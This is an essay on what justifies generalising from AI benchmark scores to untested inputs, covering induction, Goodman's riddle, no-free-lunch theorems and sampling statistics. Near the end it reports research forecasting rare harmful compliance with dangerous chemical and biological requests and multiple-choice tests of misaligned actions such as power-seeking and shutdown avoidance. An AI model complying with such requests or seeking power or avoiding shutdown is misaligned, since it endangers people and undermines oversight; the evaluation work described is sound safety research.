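# What licenses generalising from benchmark results to untested inputs

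## The step from tested to untested inputs, and why it needs a licence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to evaluate AI models. Each item pairs an input, such as a question, with the answer or criterion that a person or program uses to score the response. In a small benchmark, for example, a language model might read 400 addition word problems, such as one in which a warehouse holds 4,120 crates and receives 385 more, and answer 360 of them correctly. None of the problems contains a number longer than five digits.

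The result covers only 400 inputs, and hardly anyone cares about those inputs themselves, since the people who wrote them already knew the answers. A developer, customer or regulator who reads "90%" wants to know how the model will do on problems it hasn't yet been given, and so takes a step from tested inputs to untested ones. A licence is whatever justifies that step.

A benchmark's test inputs are useful only if they represent something larger. The step from tested to untested inputs is so habitual that it turns up in definitions of a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, uses a definition in which a benchmark's datasets and metrics are "conceptualised as representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities".

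### Four claims from one score

People might take the 360 correct answers to support at least four claims, which differ a good deal in how far they extend beyond the tested inputs.

The most cautious claim, which we can call the same-source claim, is that the model will get about 90% of further problems right if they come from the same templates and the same range of numbers. A claim's target population is all the inputs, tested and untested, that the claim is about. Here, that is every problem the templates could produce with numbers of up to five digits.

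The longer-numbers claim is that the model will also do well on word problems with numbers longer than any in the 400 items, such as a warehouse holding 41,203,877 crates. The other-tasks claim is that it will also do well on different kinds of arithmetic, such as subtraction, multiplication or working out a discount.

In practice, people say that the model can add. This capability claim doesn't specify a population of inputs. A speaker may intend it as shorthand for the same-source and longer-numbers claims together, or may mean that the model has a skill or procedure that produces the right answers. It also isn't obvious that 360 right answers out of 400 are enough to support the claim. We would probably say that a ten-year-old who missed one short sum in ten can add, but we would consider a pocket calculator with the same error rate faulty.

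One of these claims can be true while another is false. A calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly until the total no longer fits, so someone who tested it on short sums would be right about other short sums but wrong about long ones. A program that only adds would satisfy the claim about longer numbers but not the one about other tasks.

Even the same-source claim goes beyond the data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes a model's empirical error, its average error on the items in the evaluation set, from its expected error, the average over everything their source could produce. In the addition case, the empirical error is 40/400, or 0.10, which anyone can check, but nobody has observed the expected error. Inferring it from the empirical error requires assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call generalization conditions. One is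 that the evaluation data are independent of the model. If the developer had trained the model on the 400 problems, its 90% accuracy might reflect memory.

For claims that reach further, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two conditions: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts that the benchmark's makers intended. The second condition is harder to pin down, but for the crates it presumably means that the model learned addition rather than something else that gives the same answers on short numbers. An evaluator cannot tell which it learned by counting correct answers on short numbers. This problem long predates AI, and it has an older and a newer version.

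### Hume's argument

David Hume published the old version of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739, and a shorter one in 1748. He used everyday examples, such as the inference that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because past loaves have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets the argument out in numbered steps. With the crates in place of the bread, they run roughly as follows.

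1. The evaluator observes that the model got 90% of the tested problems right and infers that it will get about 90% of some untested problems right.
2. This inference presupposes that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.
3. An argument for that presupposition must proceed either by pure reasoning or from experience.
4. Pure reasoning will not do, because the presupposition could be false without contradiction. A model that gets 360 of these 400 problems right and every other problem wrong is easy to conceive.
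5. Experience will not do either. Any argument from experience extends what people have observed to what they have not, and so takes for granted the very resemblance in question.
6. So there is no argument for the presupposition, and the inference that rests on it has no justification.

Step 4 applies even when the subject is arithmetic, where reasoning alone can establish the correct answers. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume divides the objects of enquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact. One of his examples of a relation of ideas is that three times five equals half of thirty. The correct answer to every problem in the benchmark is a truth of that kind, but whether this model will give the correct answer is a matter of fact, which mathematics about sums cannot settle.

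The 400 results alone imply nothing about the 401st, even though a trained model is a mathematical object. Its fixed numerical settings determine its output on any input, but calculating its output for an untested input is just testing it. It also doesn't help that the computer will run tomorrow as it runs today. Hume worried that the course of nature might change, but the evaluator can grant that it never will and still not know whether the model handles long numbers as it handles short ones.

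An evaluator would most naturally answer Hume on step 5 with a track record: earlier models that scored 90% on problems like these went on to score about 90% on new ones, so this one should too. That is a good reason in ordinary life, but it is also an inference from observed models to an unobserved one, so it needs the same sort of licence as the inference it was meant to support.

Scholars disagree about how sceptical Hume was. He accepted that people make such inferences and attributed them to custom, a kind of natural instinct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he rarely used the word "induction", and almost nobody before the twentieth century considered him an inductive sceptic. Some interpreters think he was only describing the psychology of how the mind moves from past to future. On their reading, the conclusion about justification in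 step 6 goes beyond anything he claimed.

A more useful reply for benchmarks is to reject step 2. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume slid from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is some one assumption that every inductive inference needs". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) notes that this reply matches how people argue in actual enquiries. Someone defending the same-source claim doesn't have to prove that nature is uniform, only to defend a local assumption, such as that the new problems come from the same templates. The longer-numbers claim needs a different local assumption, perhaps that the model treats a sixth digit as it treats a fifth, and an evaluator could have good evidence for one and none for the other. Hume's circle then becomes a regress, since each local assumption needs support, which brings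 assumptions of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think that the local view defeats the sceptic, but it does narrow what an evaluator has to justify.

### Goodman's new riddle

Even if we grant the evaluator that untested inputs resemble tested ones, we still need to know in what respect. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this into what he called the new riddle of induction.

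Goodman defined "grue", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes, so that it applies to things examined before some future time *t* if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they imply different colours for the first emerald examined after *t*.

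The addition benchmark has the same structure, but without invented colours. One description of the model is that it gets about nine in ten addition problems right, whatever the length of the numbers. Another is that it does so only for numbers of up to five digits and fails on longer ones. Both descriptions fit every tested item.

More data of the same kind would not help the evaluator choose between "adds" and "adds up to five digits, otherwise fails". Another 40,000 problems from the same templates would only shrink the confidence interval around the 90%. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them made that evidence more probable than the other did, and these two give the same probability to every result on a short problem. The evaluator's odds should therefore be the same after the test as before it. A single six-digit problem would be more informative than all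 40,000. If the model gets it right, the five-digit description is false. If the model gets it wrong, the odds shift by a factor of ten towards the five-digit description, because that description made failure certain while "adds" gave it one chance in ten.

That is a good reason to test longer numbers, but it does not solve the riddle. Once the model has passed at six digits, the hypothesis "adds up to six digits, otherwise fails" fits the new results as well as the earlier hypothesis fitted the old ones. The boundary could also depend on any other feature that the tested items happen to share, such as being in English, putting the larger number first, or being about crates.

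Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to benchmarks in a more realistic setting. Success on a set of legal questions might count as "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions from supplied text", or "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". These descriptions can agree on every scored item but differ when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a live search for current authority. Reynolds points out that adding more items written under the same narrow rule may not distinguish any of them.

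Goodman called a description projectible if people can reasonably extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and the riddle is to say why. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, distinguishes this from Hume's problem of whether a prediction is likely to be true. Goodman asks why anyone counts one prediction as a legitimate conjecture and dismisses another based on the same data, which is a question about the predictor's own assumptions. Scorzato offers a solution but reports that, after seventy years, no solution is widely accepted.

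Goodman argued that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Most people first think "adds" is simpler because the rival description has an extra clause, but other words would reverse that. Suppose a model "sadds" if it gets problems of up to five digits right and longer ones wrong, and "ladds" if it does the reverse. Someone who grew up with these words would have to explain "adds" as "sadds up to five digits and ladds beyond", and would think it contrived. Goodman himself preferred words with a record of successful prediction.

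Another reply comes from formal learning theory, which studies how reliably a method of inquiry gets to the truth. Suppose an inquirer conjectures that all emeralds are green until a blue one turns up, and then switches to the version of "grue" that fits. If the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are all grue for some time *t*, this inquirer eventually settles on the correct answer in every case. An inquirer who always bets on the next version of "grue" never settles if all emeralds are in fact green. This gives a reason to prefer the first method that does not rest on a prejudice against odd words. It helps only a little with benchmarks, because the guarantee holds only for an inquirer who keeps examining emeralds past every possible *t*, and a fixed benchmark that stops at five digits has no inputs past the first boundary. Even for someone who keeps testing,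 the method gives no assurance that the current conjecture is true.

Saul Kripke used the same construction, two functions that agree on every case checked so far, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with addition as the example. He imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57, and defined a function "quus" that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person *meant* plus, which is a question about meaning, whereas Goodman's is about prediction.

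### The no-free-lunch argument

Goodman's riddle needs only one rival hypothesis, while the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning consider all the rivals at once. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems in the 1990s, was writing about learning algorithms, which receive labelled examples and predict the labels of new ones. An evaluator who extrapolates from a benchmark has the same job, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels.

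Consider a smaller version of the addition case, with 20 possible inputs, of which the evaluator has tested 10. The model may be right or wrong on each of the other 10, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to complete the record, all consistent with the test results. If every completion has the same weight, the model has an even chance of being right on any particular untested input, because it is right in 512 completions and wrong in 512. On average, it gets 5 of the 10 untested inputs right. It gets exactly 5 right in 252 completions and all 10 right in one. These figures are the same whether the model got all 10 tested inputs right or all 10 wrong, so under this weighting the test results provide no evidence about the untested inputs.

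Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with eight kinds of oatmeal. A taster has tried six, and each of the other two has two possible outcomes, which makes four cases. Whatever rule the taster uses to predict the outcomes, it makes no mistakes in one case, one mistake in two cases, and two mistakes in the fourth. A rule that predicts the pattern so far will continue therefore does no better on average than a rule that predicts the opposite. Wolpert's example has two scientists choosing among the same prediction methods. One picks the method that did best on held-out data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Across all possible problems, the two scientists outperform each other equally often.

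This apparent proof that benchmark scores are worthless depends entirely on the equal weights. Equal weighting is a strong assumption, though it looks like the natural choice for someone who knows nothing. It treats each untested input as a separate toss of a fair coin, with no connection to any other input. Anyone who believes that already believes that tests provide no information about untested cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier critique by Rao and colleagues, which describes a world with such weights as one "in which learning is impossible".

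The evaluator could also be even-handed by spreading the weight equally over the 21 possible totals, from 0 to 20 right answers, and then within each total over the different ways of reaching it. After ten right out of ten, the probability that the next answer is right would be 11/12. The probability that the remaining ten are all right would be slightly better than one in two, compared with one in 1,024 under the first scheme. Both schemes are even-handed, but the test is informative about the remaining questions only under the second, and the results do not determine which scheme to use.

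Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever recommended equal weights. He writes that they are a tool for comparing methods without first assuming anything about which problems will arise. He also warns his critics that it is not enough to observe that the real world is not a series of coin tosses. Many unequal weightings favour the perverse scientist, so anyone who prefers the sensible scientist must argue for a weighting that favours that scientist.

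Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. They argue that Wolpert's conclusion that all methods are equivalent also depends on a weighting, and that he has given no good reason for that weighting or for supposing that possible worlds have weights at all. Without equal weights, one can still prove that any rule that goes from data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule is therefore biased towards some situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but don't see it as a problem, because many standard machine learning methods take both the data and an explicit set of hypotheses that the user is prepared to consider. The user supplies the bias by choosing the set, and it can then be proved that the method does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in it.

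The addition case shows the limits of such a proof. Suppose the evaluator considers 20 hypotheses, each of which predicts success up to some number of digits, from 1 to 20, and failure after that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for the standard method, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data. With 400 independently drawn items, that bound is the square root of (ln 20)/800, or about 0.06, so the evaluator can expect the chosen hypothesis to have an error rate within about six percentage points of the best one's. This guarantee is sound, but it covers inputs from the same source as the 400 items. On those inputs, every cut-off from 5 to 20 makes the same predictions, so the guarantee gives the evaluator no basis for predicting success or failure on six-digit numbers.

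Although their tone suggests a wider disagreement, neither side thinks data alone can justify a prediction, and both would ask the evaluator to say what connects the untested inputs with the tested ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that if someone asks for a justification of that connection, and then of whatever supports it, the questions soon stop being about machine learning and become Hume's problem of induction. I think they are right, which is why the theorem is no reason to distrust benchmarks more than any other evidence.

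### Four answers

The practical question is which assumption could justify the step from tested to untested inputs. There are four main answers, and none requires refuting Hume first.

On the sampling view, evaluators can generalise from a score if they drew the test items at random from the target population, because the score then carries over to that population within a margin of error they can calculate. Nominalism about capabilities holds that "can add" only groups or summarises performances and names no further property of the model, so a prediction has to rest on the record of performances and on which ways of grouping them have held up before. Essentialism about capabilities holds that the ability to add is a real and stable property of the model that causes its correct answers, and that a good test licenses claims about untested inputs by showing that the model has this property.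 ("Nominalist" and "essentialist" are philosophers' labels, and few evaluation researchers apply either to themselves.) The remaining view is that each claim needs its own licence and no general one exists, so anyone who claims that the model can add eight-digit numbers needs evidence about long numbers, even if they have already shown that it can add short ones.

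## The sampling view: random selection supplies the licence

On the sampling view, a benchmark is a kind of opinion poll. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate how 40 million will vote without a theory of why people vote as they do. Similarly, an evaluator who tests a model on inputs chosen at random from a huge set can estimate how often it would succeed across the whole set without a theory of how the model works.

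The evaluator first has to specify the model, including its settings and any standing instructions, and the target population, such as every word problem that the crate templates can produce with numbers of up to five digits. The model either gets each problem right or doesn't, or, if its output varies from run to run, has some probability of getting it right. Its average success over the whole population is therefore a definite number, although nobody has calculated it. If a lottery gives every problem the same chance of selection, the average over the 400 selected problems will probably be close to the population average, and the evaluator can calculate how close.

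All the randomness in this argument comes from the lottery, so the calculation is the same whether the model adds as a calculator does, recites memorised sums, or fails whenever a number contains a 7. This is the view's great strength, and it makes Goodman's riddle much less of a problem. An evaluator with a random sample doesn't have to decide between "adds" and "adds unless there is a 7". Problems containing a 7 turn up in the sample about as often as in the population, so any failures on them have already lowered the score by about the right amount, and the same is true of features that nobody has thought of.

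Random selection licenses conclusions only about average performance across the population. A model that succeeds on 90% of the problems in a population may fail every problem of a type that makes up the other 10%.

### Three conditions

The inference runs from the model's empirical error on the tested items to its expected error over everything their source could produce. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives three conditions that together justify it:

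1. The evaluation data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them.
2. The items are independent draws from one and the same distribution (statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.").
3. There are enough items for the empirical error to be a reasonable approximation.

These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones often are too. The inference can still be valid if some test items are reused, though the error bounds may be much wider. Random sampling from a finite population can replace the i.i.d. assumption, and for data that arrive over time, it may be enough that their statistical pattern doesn't drift. The number of items needed depends on how precise the conclusion has to be.

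The second condition causes the most trouble because no one can test it directly. A list of 400 results looks the same whether the problems were chosen by lottery or by someone who favoured problems about crates. The evidence has to come from the history of the benchmark, which is often messy. The makers of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, collected pictures through web search engines and filtered out labels on which human labellers disagreed. Nobody can say exactly which population of pictures that procedure samples. The crate templates are an unusually favourable case because a program can fill in the numbers at random.

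### What 360 right answers out of 400 support

Suppose a program drew the 400 addition problems at random. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the score on a single problem has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Substituting the observed 0.9 for *p* gives 0.09/400, or 0.000225. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.015, so the score of 90% has a typical sampling error of 1.5 percentage points.

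By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of such a curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 90% plus or minus 2.9 points, or about 87% to 93%. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the procedure many times, drawing 400 fresh problems each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

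An evaluator who distrusts the bell-curve approximation can use Hoeffding's inequality instead. For any population and any number *n* of independent draws, the chance that the sample average differs from the true average by more than *e* is at most 2 exp(−2*ne*²). Setting this bound to 5% with 400 items gives *e* = √(ln 40/800), which is about 0.068. The interval is now 6.8 points either way, or roughly 83 to 97%. It is wider because it has to hold even for the least favourable population.

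The size of the population doesn't appear in either calculation. Four hundred random items work as well for ten billion problems as for ten million. The error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes 1,600 items.

This is textbook statistics, but language model evaluations were slow to adopt it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that error bars were still largely missing from question-and-answer benchmarks, and recommended that developers print the standard error in brackets under every score. Miller also distinguished error due to the choice of questions from error due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces only the second. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut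 the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Miller derives these formulas by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption is nearly true of the crate problems but false for questions that experts wrote one by one. For those questions, an interval based on it shows how much the score would vary if they had been drawn at random from such a population.

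Even when questions are drawn at random, the normal approximation can fail on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true success rates and counted how often the approximation's intervals contained those rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks fared worse. When a model answers every question correctly, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never errs.

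Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the normal formula with either the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from equal weight on every success rate between 0 and 1. For a model with 20 right answers out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%, while the normal formula gives 100%. With 360 out of 400, the choice hardly matters, because the Wilson interval is about 87 to 93%, the same as the normal one.

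### Items that come in groups

All these figures assume that each item is drawn independently, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or many problems made from one template. Suppose the 400 addition problems come from 80 templates, each used with five sets of numbers. If the model gets one problem wrong because of the template's wording, it will probably get others from that template wrong too, so the fifth problem from a template adds less information than the first.

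Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of *m* items, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the variance triples. The standard error rises from 1.5 points to 2.6, and the interval widens to about 85 to 95%. The 400 problems give about as much precision as 133 independent ones.

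Real benchmarks show effects of this size. Miller recomputed the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores to account for the grouping. The standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which consists of the same school mathematics questions in several languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

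Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing benchmarks from a large pool of GSM-Symbolic problems and scoring a small mathematics model on them. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each of its school mathematics templates. When each draw took 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent stayed about equally wide, so an evaluator using them would not have noticed the difference, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

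The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, using the public results of 129 AI systems. The repository typically accounted for only about 3% of the variance in success, compared with about three quarters for the mathematics templates. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

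It is impossible to tell how much groups differ from a sample of very few of them. The usual remedy, once the data are collected, is to resample whole groups and see how much the average moves. Qiu tried this on sets of 40 tasks from a single repository, and none of the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score, because there was only one group to resample. It worked to estimate the variation between repositories from systems that other people had already tested on the full benchmark. This is sensible, but it assumes that the new system's scores vary across repositories roughly as the old systems' scores did, which random selection does not guarantee.

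### Wording, runs and scorers

Besides choosing each item's content, an evaluator decides how to word the instructions, how many times to run the model, and which person or program scores the answers. A different choice might have given a different score. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends sampling to all these choices. In this theory, each kind of choice is a facet, and the particular wording or scorer in a study is one draw from a larger universe of acceptable ones.

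In a generalizability study, the evaluator crosses the facets, for example by pairing every item with every wording and every scorer, and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each facet and each combination of facets. In a decision study, the evaluator then uses those estimates to predict the precision of another design. If we ignore the combinations, the variance of an average score is the item variance divided by the number of items, plus the wording variance divided by the number of wordings, plus the scorer variance divided by the number of scorers.

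Adding items therefore shrinks only part of the error. Suppose the choice of wording shifts the addition score with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 problems in one wording, the total standard error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points. Using 40,000 problems in that wording reduces the error only to 2.0 points, while spreading the original 400 over four wordings reduces it to 1.8.

Messing (2026) applied the theory to AI evaluation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In one test on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three language models judged whether 141 responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreement between judges about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt alone contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs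 no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the items and under 3% from the wording. It seems that an evaluator has to run a pilot study to find out which facet matters. For the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost.

Wording matters much more in some comparisons. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a published statistic that is measured using a prompt stating that an evaluation is under way. Many prompts fit that description, and different ones rank the models differently. In every model family tested, the choice of prompt could even change the sign of the correlation between the statistic and model size. Adding evaluation items can't repair such a comparison if the researcher uses only one prompt, but averaging over more prompts can.

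It is less clear that anyone samples wordings or scorers in the way the theory requires. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay marking, treats its tasks and raters as representative draws from larger universes. But it had only two tasks of each type and two human raters, and samples that small would not be representative even if they were drawn at random. Messing treats items and wordings as random draws but judge models as fixed, arguing that evaluators choose their judges deliberately and seldom want to generalise to all possible judges. That seems right, and much the same reasoning could apply to most prompts.

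Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe the creation of a benchmark item as two draws, first of a question and then of a way to phrase it. Benchmark makers control the first draw, but they usually write only one phrasing per question, and nobody knows the distribution of phrasings that people would naturally use. An evaluator who averages over ten paraphrases learns only about the paraphrases that one person or program came up with. The theory is still valuable because it shows choices that a plain interval doesn't show. But as Reynolds notes, it generalises only over the facets that a study has declared.

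### Does sampling answer Hume?

So far the sampling view looks like good practice with limited scope, but in 1947 the philosopher Donald Williams argued that sampling solves the problem of induction. David Stove developed the argument in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets it out.

Williams starts with a form of reasoning that he regards as part of logic. If 90% of the rabbits in a population are white, and this is a rabbit from that population, then the probability that it is white is 90%. He then applies this reasoning to samples. In any large population of addition problems, more than 95% of the possible subsets of 400 problems have a success rate within five points of the model's success rate on the whole population, whatever that rate is. This is a fact about counting, and it doesn't presuppose that nature is uniform or that untested problems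 resemble tested ones.

The tested problems are one of those subsets, and nearly all the subsets match the population, so this one very probably does. The model got 90% of the tested problems right, so it very probably gets about 90% of the population right. If the argument works, Hume overlooked a piece of pure reasoning that leads from the observed to the unobserved, and its conclusion is no less legitimate for being only probable.

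Several critics replied that the argument is valid only if the evaluator drew the subset at random, so that every subset had the same chance of being chosen. Otherwise, the fact that most subsets are typical does not show that this one is. Defenders such as Patrick Maher, Scott Campbell and James Franklin answered that nobody needs to know that the draw was random, only to have no reason to think that the selection favoured some cases over others. They accept that such a reason would defeat the inference, but without one they think it rational to treat the sample like any other, while admitting that it might be one of the few atypical ones.

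This reply gives little support to generalising from benchmarks, because evaluators usually do have a reason to think their sample is atypical. They know that question writers prefer questions with short, checkable answers. In the addition case, they know that no problem in the benchmark has a number longer than five digits. Hardly any of the possible sets of 400 problems with numbers of up to ten digits contain only numbers that short. The benchmark is therefore so unusual in the length of its numbers that the defenders' own rule forbids treating it as typical of the larger population.

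An evaluator who actually draws the test inputs at random is much better placed, and doesn't have to appeal to ignorance. They still have to assume that the draw is unrelated to the model's mistakes. This is an assumption about the world, of the local kind that Sober described, and a sceptic could ask what justifies it. But it concerns a random number generator, which people can inspect and test separately, rather than an unknown model's behaviour on unknown inputs.

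A second, deeper objection, from Ian Hacking and also from Maher (who defended Williams on the random draw), applies even if the draw is perfectly random. Williams's counting shows that the statement "this sample matches its population" is true of most samples one might draw. He concludes that the statement is credible for this particular sample, given the 90% he observed in it. But a high probability across all possible samples does not imply a high probability given the one observed.

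The equal weights of the no-free-lunch argument show the gap. Suppose there are 10,000 addition problems, and every possible record of right and wrong answers gets the same weight. Before the draw, a random sample of 400 has a better than 95% chance of landing within five points of the population's rate, as Williams says. But nearly all of these records have a rate close to 50%. An evaluator with these weights who then sees 360 right answers has to conclude that the sample is highly unrepresentative, and will still expect the model to get only half of the other 9,600 problems right. The score therefore gives this evaluator no information about the remaining problems, even though the sample was random and the counting is correct.

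Hardly anyone would accept those weights. Someone who spreads the weight equally over the possible totals, from 0 to 10,000 right answers, will get a probability of 361/402, or just under 90%, that the model answers the next random problem correctly. That is the answer everyone wanted, but random selection did not supply the weights behind it. (Bayesians trace such weights to further judgements, for instance that the order of the cases makes no difference.) Williams's argument therefore does not fully answer Hume. The guarantee about the procedure still holds, and it is more than most arguments from benchmark scores can offer. Evaluators who draw at random and report 95% intervals will be wrong about one time in twenty, whatever their models are like inside.

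### Inputs that nobody sampled

The guarantee covers only inputs that had a chance of selection. Suppose that 30% of the problems users will give the model are of a kind that never appears in the benchmark, such as problems with long numbers, and that the model gets exactly 90% of the other kinds right. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is its unknown success rate on the missing kind. The overall rate could be anywhere from 63% (if *q* is 0) to 93% (if *q* is 1), and the sample provides no evidence about where in that range it falls.

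Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not keep narrowing as more data are added. With 400 items, sampling error on the tested part widens it slightly, to about 61 to 95%. With 40 million items from the same templates, it would still run from 63 to 93%. That 30-point width equals the share of inputs that nobody sampled. The evaluator can't learn this share from the benchmark and has to get it from knowledge of what users do.

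The bound can also be reassuringly narrow. If long numbers make up 1% of users' problems, overall success lies between 89.1% and 90.1% however the model does on them. A company that cares only about its average can then ignore them. But the bound doesn't show how well the model will do for a person whose shipment has a nine-digit stock number. The claim about longer numbers concerns the missing group itself, and the sampling view doesn't license that claim until somebody samples from the group.

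A selection rule that looks fair can exclude whole groups. In Qiu's experiment with 40 tasks from one repository, only three of the 12 repositories had enough tasks to be eligible, so no task from the other nine could appear. Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but Qiu points out that this doesn't work here because there are no results from the nine repositories to weight.

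### Failures too rare to appear

Averages are also the wrong quantity when a single failure could be a disaster. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 random requests for dangerous information and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. So the evaluator can rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not rates below it. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*.

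For a model that receives a million such requests, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. Popular models receive billions of requests, so no random sample of practical size can show that a failure will never happen in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get past this limit by extracting more information from each trial. A model that refuses a request once might comply on the thousandth attempt, so they estimated the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, either from many repeated outputs or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures then yields 1,000 small probabilities, some much larger than others, and they extrapolate from the largest.

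Suppose the riskiest query in a typical hundred has a failure probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a failure probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, while the number of queries grew tenfold. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will again shrink the exponent by a third. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a failure probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues put the probabilities on a scale where this pattern is a straight line, fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation set, and extend it.

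They tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the largest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and then measured it. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, and these errors are the dangerous ones because they lead a developer to think the model is safer than it is. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the riskiest ones, was too low more than twice as often. Forecasts were also fairly accurate in a separate test that used multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

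A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method still improves on the rule of three, which offers no forecast at all. Like any sampling argument, it requires the evaluation queries and the later ones to come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may change their approach. It also needs an extra assumption, that the line stays straight beyond the last measured query. This assumption has some mathematical support, because under fairly general conditions the extreme values of a random quantity follow one of three known patterns, and the straight line corresponds to one of them. But random selection does not guarantee that a given set of queries follows that pattern, or that ten queries reach far enough into the extremes to show it. When Jones and colleagues measured the probabilities by repeated sampling, many of the extreme values lay close to a line, but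 not all.

The same evaluation data also fit a line that is straight up to the thousandth query and then bends, which is Goodman's problem again. The authors could check for a bend only because they also generated the larger sets of queries, which were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets. They suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. But going from 90,000 queries to nine billion means another factor of 100,000, a longer stretch of the line than any they tested.

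## The nominalist view: a capability is a summary of performances

A cricketer's batting average summarises their past innings. Selectors use it to predict next season's runs without thinking that it is something inside the player that causes the runs. Nominalists treat "can add" the same way. The phrase summarises a model's performances on addition problems and doesn't name any of the model's internal workings. On this view, an evaluator predicting how a model will do on untested inputs has only its past performances to go on.

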